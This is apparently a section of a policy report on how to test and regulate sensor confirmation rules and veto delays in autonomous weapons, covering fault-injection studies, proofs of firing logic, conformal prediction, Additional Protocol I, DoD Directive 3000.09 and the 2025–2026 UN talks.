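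The reliability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011) in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though people have often cited it that way. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar position in the safety standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

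### Stress tests and simulation

When failures are too rare to wait for, engineers can test under harsher conditions. A bridge that carries twice its normal load should also carry the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini object that software lacks this continuity, so they regard stress tests of software as mainly a way to find bugs. A program may handle 200 aircraft on the screen and fail with 37 because messages arrive in an unusual order.

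Passing a severe sensor test doesn't guarantee passing a milder one, although a camera that works in thick fog should also work in thin fog. Gao and colleagues studied seven camera-lidar systems and found one that kept 58 percent of its normal performance when it lost the camera completely, but stopped working when it lost only part of the camera data. They suggest that the leftover pixels contained little useful information and disrupted the system. A weapon that passes a test with its camera unplugged could therefore still fail with a half-blocked lens.

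Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials. As Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011, faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but the results are still in doubt unless the simulator and the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. When testing a confirmation rule, if the programmers generate radar noise and camera noise separately, the simulated sensors will err independently, and even a billion runs will only reflect the programmers' assumption of independence. The simulator has to model causes of error that affect both sensors, but it can include only those the programmers have thought of.

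### Breaking the sensors on purpose

In *fault injection*, testers deliberately damage or falsify a sensor's data and observe how the whole system responds. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on Baidu Apollo, driverless-car software that combines camera and lidar data.

The researchers modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, including a cracked lens and a sensor knocked out of position. For each fault, they generated 100 simulated traffic scenarios and ran each one with and without the fault. They counted a violation only if the car had driven safely without the fault. Violations included collisions, running a red light and blocking other traffic. A search program kept the most harmful settings of each fault and varied them to find worse ones. The researchers repeated everything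 ten times.

| Injected fault | Average violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera tilted | 0.6 |
| Overexposed camera | 28.1 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Strong light on the lidar | 65.7 |
| Lidar tilted | 95 |

Apollo could usually compensate for a tilted camera by relying on the lidar, but a tilted lidar gave it false distances that the camera couldn't correct. When Gao and colleagues removed part of one sensor's data, six of their seven systems lost more performance from missing camera data than from missing lidar data. The studies used different faults and scoring, so their results don't contradict each other, but an evaluator can't assume that the sensor whose failure does the most harm in one system will also do the most harm in another.

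Tian and colleagues usually injected one fault at a time, because simultaneous faults are rare on the road. They combined faults when a single condition would cause both, and found that strong light on both sensors sharply increased violations. For a weapon that requires two sensors to agree, these faults with a shared cause matter most.

The program searched for harmful settings, so the figure of 95 is not the chance that a tilted lidar will cause a violation on an ordinary drive. Estimates of how often a lidar gets knocked out of place have to come from maintenance records, because fault injection doesn't measure this.

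The researchers also checked some results on a real car, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the lens with paper, tilted the lidar and shone a bright light at both sensors. On average, 60 percent of the selected violations recurred with the covered lens, 82 percent with the tilted lidar and 92 percent with the light. This is good evidence that the simulated dangers are often real. But the researchers repeated only cases that had gone wrong in simulation, so they did not measure how often the real car would fail where the simulated one had been safe, which is the more dangerous kind of simulator error.

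A navy could run similar tests on a ship's firing computer with the launcher disconnected. Testers would freeze the camera picture, delay the radar or shift the clock, then count the fire commands the computer issues. Measuring only how often the computer labels targets correctly would miss faults in the steps between recognition and firing.

### What a proof of the firing logic covers

A proof can cover all cases, including those a test doesn't sample. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a proof that a system produces a certain output only if two modules agree, which exactly fits a confirmation rule.

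Suppose the ship's computer may fire only if the radar and the camera both report a threat, a 20-second countdown has ended and nobody has vetoed the shot. Each sensor's report is yes or no, the veto is on or off, and the countdown has 21 values, from 20 to 0. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 21 = 168 combinations. A program called a *model checker* starts from the initial state, follows every possible change of input, and searches for a path to a shot that breaks the rule. If it finds none, the rule holds in the model for every sequence of events.

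The result covers only what the engineers wrote down:

| Event | Does the proof rule out a shot? |
|---|---|
| Only the radar reports a threat | Yes |
| Both sensors mistake an airliner for a threat | No, because firing obeys the rule |
| The radar reports a missile and the camera reports a different object | Only if the rule requires both reports to concern the same object |
| The camera froze ten seconds ago while reporting a threat | Only if the rule requires recent reports |
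| A short circuit triggers the launcher directly | No, because the signal bypasses the computer |

The third and fourth events show why an evaluator needs the exact wording of the rule. A correct proof that no missile leaves a launcher on standby would not have saved the US Navy pilot whom a Patriot battery killed in 2003, because the battery fired once standby ended.

People and proof software can also make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false.

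Still, a proof that the computer obeys the confirmation rule lets testers concentrate on the sensors and the proof's assumptions. The computer can then fire at a harmless aircraft only if both sensors are wrong or an assumption fails, so the chance of a wrong shot is at most the sum of those two chances. If the joint false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the chance that an assumption fails is 1 in 100,000, the total is at most 11 in 100,000.

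### A guarantee for uncertain labels

*Conformal prediction* gives a statistical guarantee for a classifier without requiring anyone to understand how it works. Instead of one label, the classifier gives a set of candidate labels, and the method limits how often the set omits the true one. For a limit of 5 percent, it works like this:

1. Engineers collect 999 labelled images that the classifier did not see in training. For each, they note the percentage it gives to the true label.
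2. They sort these percentages from highest to lowest and take the 950th. Suppose it is 10 percent.
3. For a new image, the set contains every label that gets at least 10 percent.

If the classifier gives 60 percent to "tank", 35 percent to "ambulance" and 5 percent to "truck", the set contains "tank" and "ambulance". A weapon designed to be cautious would fire only if every label in the set described a military target.

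If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, its true label's percentage is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being in the first 950, in which case the set includes the true label. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier will produce sets too large to be useful.

The 5 percent limit on errors is an average over all images. If 2 percent of the images show ambulances, the set of possible labels could omit "ambulance" for every one of them without the overall error rate exceeding the limit. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, but then they need enough pictures of ambulances. The errors may also be concentrated among images that get a single label, where the answer appears certain. If 200 of 1,000 images get a single label, all 50 permitted errors could be among them,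 which would make a quarter of those labels wrong.

Stricter limits need more data, as with the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration images. With fewer, the prediction set has to include every label. Applying the method to each sensor separately doesn't solve the problem of joint errors, because both sensors' prediction sets may omit the true label for the same object.

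The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when new images differ in kind from those used to set the threshold. A ranking built from summer images doesn't apply to images taken in snow, whose true labels may nearly all fall in the last 50 places. An enemy who adapts is a bigger problem, because a successful disguise is designed to put the true label last. If the true label isn't on the classifier's list, no set can include it. Some versions of the method adjust for a known shift or correct the threshold as true labels arrive, but a weapon system may never receive true labels for its targets.

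Some proposals would use a classifier's confidence to decide which detections people check. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, proposes a controller for the US Army that combines the classifier's confidence with the commander's tolerance for risk. Detections with high enough confidence could skip a human recheck, although a person would still authorise every attack. If the classifier is wrong with high confidence, as the Air Force's experimental recogniser was, its mistakes would skip the recheck too. Analysts could catch some of them by rechecking a random sample of high-confidence detections.

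### What an evaluator should ask for

A useful claim has to be specific. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the point that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so developers must make their claims explicit. "Two sensors must agree" describes a design, while "fewer than 1 in 10,000 airliners flagged in this strait, in these kinds of weather" is a claim that someone can test. An evaluator should ask for:

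- the number of independent joint trials, with every joint false alarm and joint miss, as well as each sensor's own rates;
- separate results for fog, heavy traffic, jamming and other conditions that could mislead both sensors;
- results of attacks by a team that did not build the system and has time to adapt;
- the exact firing rule that engineers proved, with every assumption and the evidence for it;
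- trials of the human veto with realistic alerts, including how often operators stopped a wrong shot in time;
- for conformal prediction, the source and date of the calibration images and the error rate for each protected class;
- the weapon's behaviour in each sensor-loss state, and during the change from one state to another.

If each of three sensors can be working, silent or wrong, there are 27 combinations, and 30,000 clean trials for each would total 810,000. Designers can reduce the number of trials needed by forbidding the weapon to fire in most of those combinations. Engineers can then prove that the computer blocks firing in them, and testers mainly need to check whether it detects that a sensor has failed. A silent sensor is usually easier to detect than one that gives wrong but plausible readings.

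Testers should also record the software version with every result, because the result may not hold after an update. Lowrance and colleagues recommend retraining classifiers periodically with new examples, including past mistakes. Retraining may improve accuracy, but it produces a different classifier, and the old one's 30,000 clean trials don't automatically apply to it. If testers kept the raw data from every sensor, they can replay recorded encounters through the new version in far less time than the original trials took. They should hide some recordings from the engineers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass. When an update changes the radar itself, the old recordings don't show what the new radar would have measured, so the ship has to collect new ones.

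## Do law and military policy require confirmation or delay?

Neither the law of war nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons specifies how many sensors must agree before a weapon fires or how long the weapon must wait. Both set general standards, which can require a second check when there is time for one. Countries negotiating new UN rules have so far taken the same approach.

### The duty to verify a target

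The closest thing to a confirmation rule in the law of war is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under it, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) treats the duty as customary law too, which generally binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

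The duty protects civilians rather than an army's own troops, so it covers an airliner but generally not a friendly fighter mistaken for a missile. Military rules, not this article, therefore governed most of the mistaken shootings that Patriot crews and the Gettysburg are known for.

An officer who chooses a particular building as a target has to verify it before launching the weapon. With an autonomous weapon, it is less clear when verification has to happen. In a hypothetical case, an operator sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres for missile launchers, without choosing a particular vehicle. Ninety minutes later, the drone finds a long truck with a raised cylinder, which could be a launcher or a concrete pump.

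Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that the duty to verify continues after launch. He divides it into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack, and identifying the particular person or object. In the example, nobody can complete the last part until the drone finds the truck. Before then, the operator also can't judge whether the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, because that assessment has to come after verification.

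On Sari's reading, what happens between finding the truck and firing at it matters legally. A second sensor could add information and show whether the first is reliable, and a pause could let a person decide whether the truck is a launcher.

According to Sari, the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests instead that the operator must fully verify the target before activating the weapon. The operator could then launch the drone only with good grounds to believe that anything matching the profile would be a lawful target throughout the search. A second sensor could strengthen those grounds by reducing misreadings, but it couldn't replace the operator's judgement.

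Sari's reading fits the purpose of the duty better, because an attack hits a particular object and not a category. However, a state could misuse it by claiming that the drone's software would verify the target later. The ICRC's reading prevents that excuse, but if applied strictly, it would rule out many searches in places where civilian and military vehicles mix. A cautious commander would satisfy both by choosing an area where mistakes are unlikely and then having the weapon or a person check each object the weapon finds.

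Some governments want more freedom than either reading would allow. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United Nations' automatic transcripts of talks that ended in September 2026, records Israel arguing that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Britain argued that control by people is only one part of the controls a state may need, but that people must still make the legal judgements. This position is compatible with Britain's 2018 promise of "an absolute guarantee" of human oversight only if decisions made well before the shot count as oversight.

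### Can "feasible" mean a second sensor or a wait?

Many states interpret "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Whether confirmation or delay is required therefore depends on how much time a crew has and which sensors are working. The table gives judgements, rather than court rulings, on how this standard applies to cases from earlier sections and to the invented drone.

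| Situation | Checks that seem feasible |
|---|---|
| Unknown jet, 180 seconds before the ship must fire | Infrared camera, IFF query and radio call |
| Fast missile skimming the sea, 17 seconds | Comparing sensors that have already detected it |
| Rocket fired at a tank, half a second | Only checks built into the defence |
| Possible launcher far behind the front, under a circling drone | A second pass, and a look by a person if the link works |

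In the first and last cases, a crew that skipped an available check would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible. In the second, the ship could lose its only chance to defend itself by waiting for a radio reply.

The legal question is whether another check could have shown that the target was civilian, not how many sensors were used. One clear view by a pilot might be enough. Agreement between two cameras that feed copies of the same network could verify nothing, because both copies could mistake an ambulance for a military target in the same way.

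The law is less clear on whether a state must buy the second sensor. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal called the duty high but not absolute. It wrote that commanders must have their forces use available technical means to identify targets, but that commanders have some discretion about which means. That suggests the duty is to use the sensors a state has, not necessarily to acquire better ones. But Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in choosing the weapon. A commander who has one drone with a data link and a thermal camera and another with neither therefore needs to justify sending the second into a town.

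Article 57 also requires those involved to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. This rule gives a veto window its legal purpose, because anyone who learns during the window that the target is civilian must stop the attack. The rule doesn't specify how long the window should be, and it offers no protection if nobody is watching.

These standards are difficult to enforce. An inquiry has to reconstruct which sensors worked, what the crew knew and how many seconds remained, usually from records the military controls. A commander can often argue that one more check would have been too dangerous.

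### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where to switch on automatic fire, for how long and against which kinds of object, so a weapon with no veto window could comply.

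Under the directive, developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures, and test again after software changes. They must also reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could cause unintended engagements. Operators must have a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also contains the rule, mentioned earlier with the LOCAAS missile, on breaking off attacks that take too long.

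A developer could use a confirmation rule to meet these requirements, but a weapon with one good sensor might also meet them. The directive sets no maximum false-alarm rate, so the Pentagon can call a weapon adequately tested without telling the public how often it fires at the wrong thing.

Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or massed attacks are exempt if they do not select people as targets. The 2023 version of the policy extended the exemption to supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. All exempt weapons must still meet the rules on human judgement and testing. The exemption depends partly on how much time an attack leaves to respond, which is also the main argument for excluding such systems from a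 mandatory delay.

The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. It also allows the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2023 version appears to have still been in force in September 2026, when *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) cited it as the requirement. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the directive's definitions because people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

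Other Pentagon policy encourages speed. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI listed fast "kill chains" among the desired results, and its 2026 strategy called for an "AI-first" force that would redesign its working methods around AI. An officer rewarded for shortening the time to a strike has a reason to skip a second check of the target, though neither strategy forbids one.

In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested that lawmakers look beyond the degree of autonomy and ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions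 afterwards. Those questions come closer to measuring a safeguard than the directive's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon has become less able to answer these questions. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Without data on mistaken strikes, nobody can tell whether the human judgement that the directive requires is preventing them.

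### From the December draft to the September elements

Countries have held talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block a new protocol.

A group of government experts spent three years writing "elements" of a possible instrument. In the draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group provisionally agreed to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The draft also said that states should:

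- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission limits without a person, including through machine learning during use;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- restrict the weapon to military objects within a defined perimeter.

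These limits reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. A drone that searches for ten minutes and may fire once can do less damage than one that searches all day with ten missiles. But the false-alarm rate for each object could stay the same.

Because the item uses "and/or", a weapon can satisfy it by destroying itself when its mission ends, even if no person can stop it earlier. The skeets in a CBU-105 bomb, for example, self-destruct within seconds, and no one has a chance to stop them. "In time" is also undefined, so a switch that stops the next shot but not the current one might qualify.

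The draft also called for realistic testing and measures against automation bias. It contained no required number of sensors and no minimum delay.

During the last week of talks, delegates argued about whether people had to be able to intervene while a weapon was operating. One proposed phrase would have required people to remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that an air-defence crew with only seconds to act could not intervene meaningfully. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" because readers might take "human judgment and control" to mean continuous control.

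In the ICRC's view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack. It did not ask for constant control over the weapon. It wanted autonomous weapons restricted to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. An object that is a target only because of its current use, such as a school occupied by soldiers, may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC and several governments also asked to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the chair's latest wording had dropped.

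The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
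| Applicable law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Narrower: only humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | Weapon designers and developers must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Number of sensors | None | None reported |
| Minimum delay | None | None reported |

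Human Rights Watch adds that negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft did not contain those words, so negotiators seem to have added them to a later draft and then removed them. The removal matters for confirmation rules because an evaluator needs evidence of reliability to know whether a second sensor works, and a traceable record to find out why both sensors failed when they do.

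The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result more favourably. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcripts, he says it requires control and human judgement, includes measures for exercising them, and requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. His summary gives no numbers, and during the final week the ICRC had said that the draft measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds", including for area and time.

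The elements also provisionally define which weapons the talks cover. The chair put on record that the description depends on a system's capabilities, not its intended purpose. It includes a weapon that finds individual vehicles after people choose a category such as "tanks", but not one that attacks only a particular enemy formation people have chosen. This is close to the line in the US directive. A confirmation rule doesn't change which side of that line a weapon falls on, because a munition that checks shape and heat still selects its own target.

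According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the elements with the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

### The outcome of 21 November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the elements. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026).

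The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or a set of political commitments. Another decision that requires consensus could still fail.

Russia had said in September that it considers existing humanitarian law fully applicable and sees no convincing case for extra restrictions. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. A state could then count a five-second veto, a list of permitted targets or the decision to launch as sufficient control.

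Treaty supporters answer that leaving so much to each government will produce conflicting standards. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" and said that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. The November compromise requires the experts to develop an instrument, but it doesn't give Austria the treaty negotiations it wanted.

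The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or are not under meaningful human control and to regulate other autonomous systems, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Both proposals would ban a weapon that targets people even if it had an additional sensor.

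The counts of supporters measure different things. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations based on the experts' text, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that the ICRC describes as a call "to negotiate an instrument", as Anews reports. An instrument need not be binding, so some of the 163 may oppose a treaty.

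Supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, where a few countries couldn't block the text. Other governments did this for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A treaty made that way could be stricter, but it wouldn't bind the large arms producers that stayed out.

### Fixed numbers or general standards?

Weapons treaties can include numbers. Under the convention's amended protocol on mines, at most 10 percent of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. At most one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. The treaty on cluster munitions likewise includes criteria for the number and weight of submunitions. With these numbers, a manufacturer knows exactly what to build, and a laboratory can test a sample.

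A required number of sensors would be a much poorer measure of safety. Two sensors whose false alarms coincide prevent no more wrong shots than one, as calculated earlier. A manufacturer could comply by adding a cheap second camera that shares the first one's software and lens cover and makes the same errors.

Lawmakers could instead set a maximum joint false-alarm rate, such as 1 in 10,000. This rate measures what the public cares about, but a state would need the 30,000 or so clean joint trials described earlier to show that a system met this limit. The treaty would also have to limit missed threats or let each state set its own limit. Governments that keep their weapons' weaknesses secret would be unlikely to publish either figure.

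A minimum delay is simpler to specify. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a five-second minimum to Congress. It would be the same for every covered operator, whether the unknown object was a truck they could take an hour to assess or a jet that left them less time.

Outsiders would find both kinds of rule hard to check. An inspector can weigh a submunition, but a delay or a confirmation rule is usually a software setting that an army can change quickly. The inspector would need the code or a trustworthy record of each engagement. Türkiye said on the record that the September report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. The December draft made even the exchange of legal-review practices voluntary, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

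Numerical rules are therefore more promising in national law and military orders than in a treaty between rivals. A parliament can give its own auditors access to secret logs, and a navy can replay a recorded engagement to check whether the computer waited before firing. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to get access to such logs or recordings.

General standards are more flexible than numerical limits. "Context-appropriate" control, for example, can require a radio call to a distant jet but only an automatic cross-check before firing at a missile. A standard can also cover sensors that haven't been invented yet. But if a navy shoots down an airliner after five seconds of supervision, there is no fixed limit to settle whether that was appropriate in the context.

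A treaty could combine the two by requiring each state to choose its own limits before using a weapon and to record them. The ICRC's position in the talks comes close to this. It regards every measure on targets, time and area as mandatory but accepts that the details will vary from case to case.

For the warship in the strait, the record might specify that the radar and the camera must both identify a jet as a threat, that the crew must radio it for at least 30 seconds, and that the computer holds fire if nobody approves the shot. A separate entry might allow automatic fire at missiles for four hours, after which a commander has to renew the permission. The navy could change these limits when a war began, but an officer would have to sign the change.

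Under such a rule, a government could still choose lax limits, and other countries might never see them. But after a mistaken shooting, investigators could compare the ship's log with limits an officer had set before anyone knew what the radar would find.
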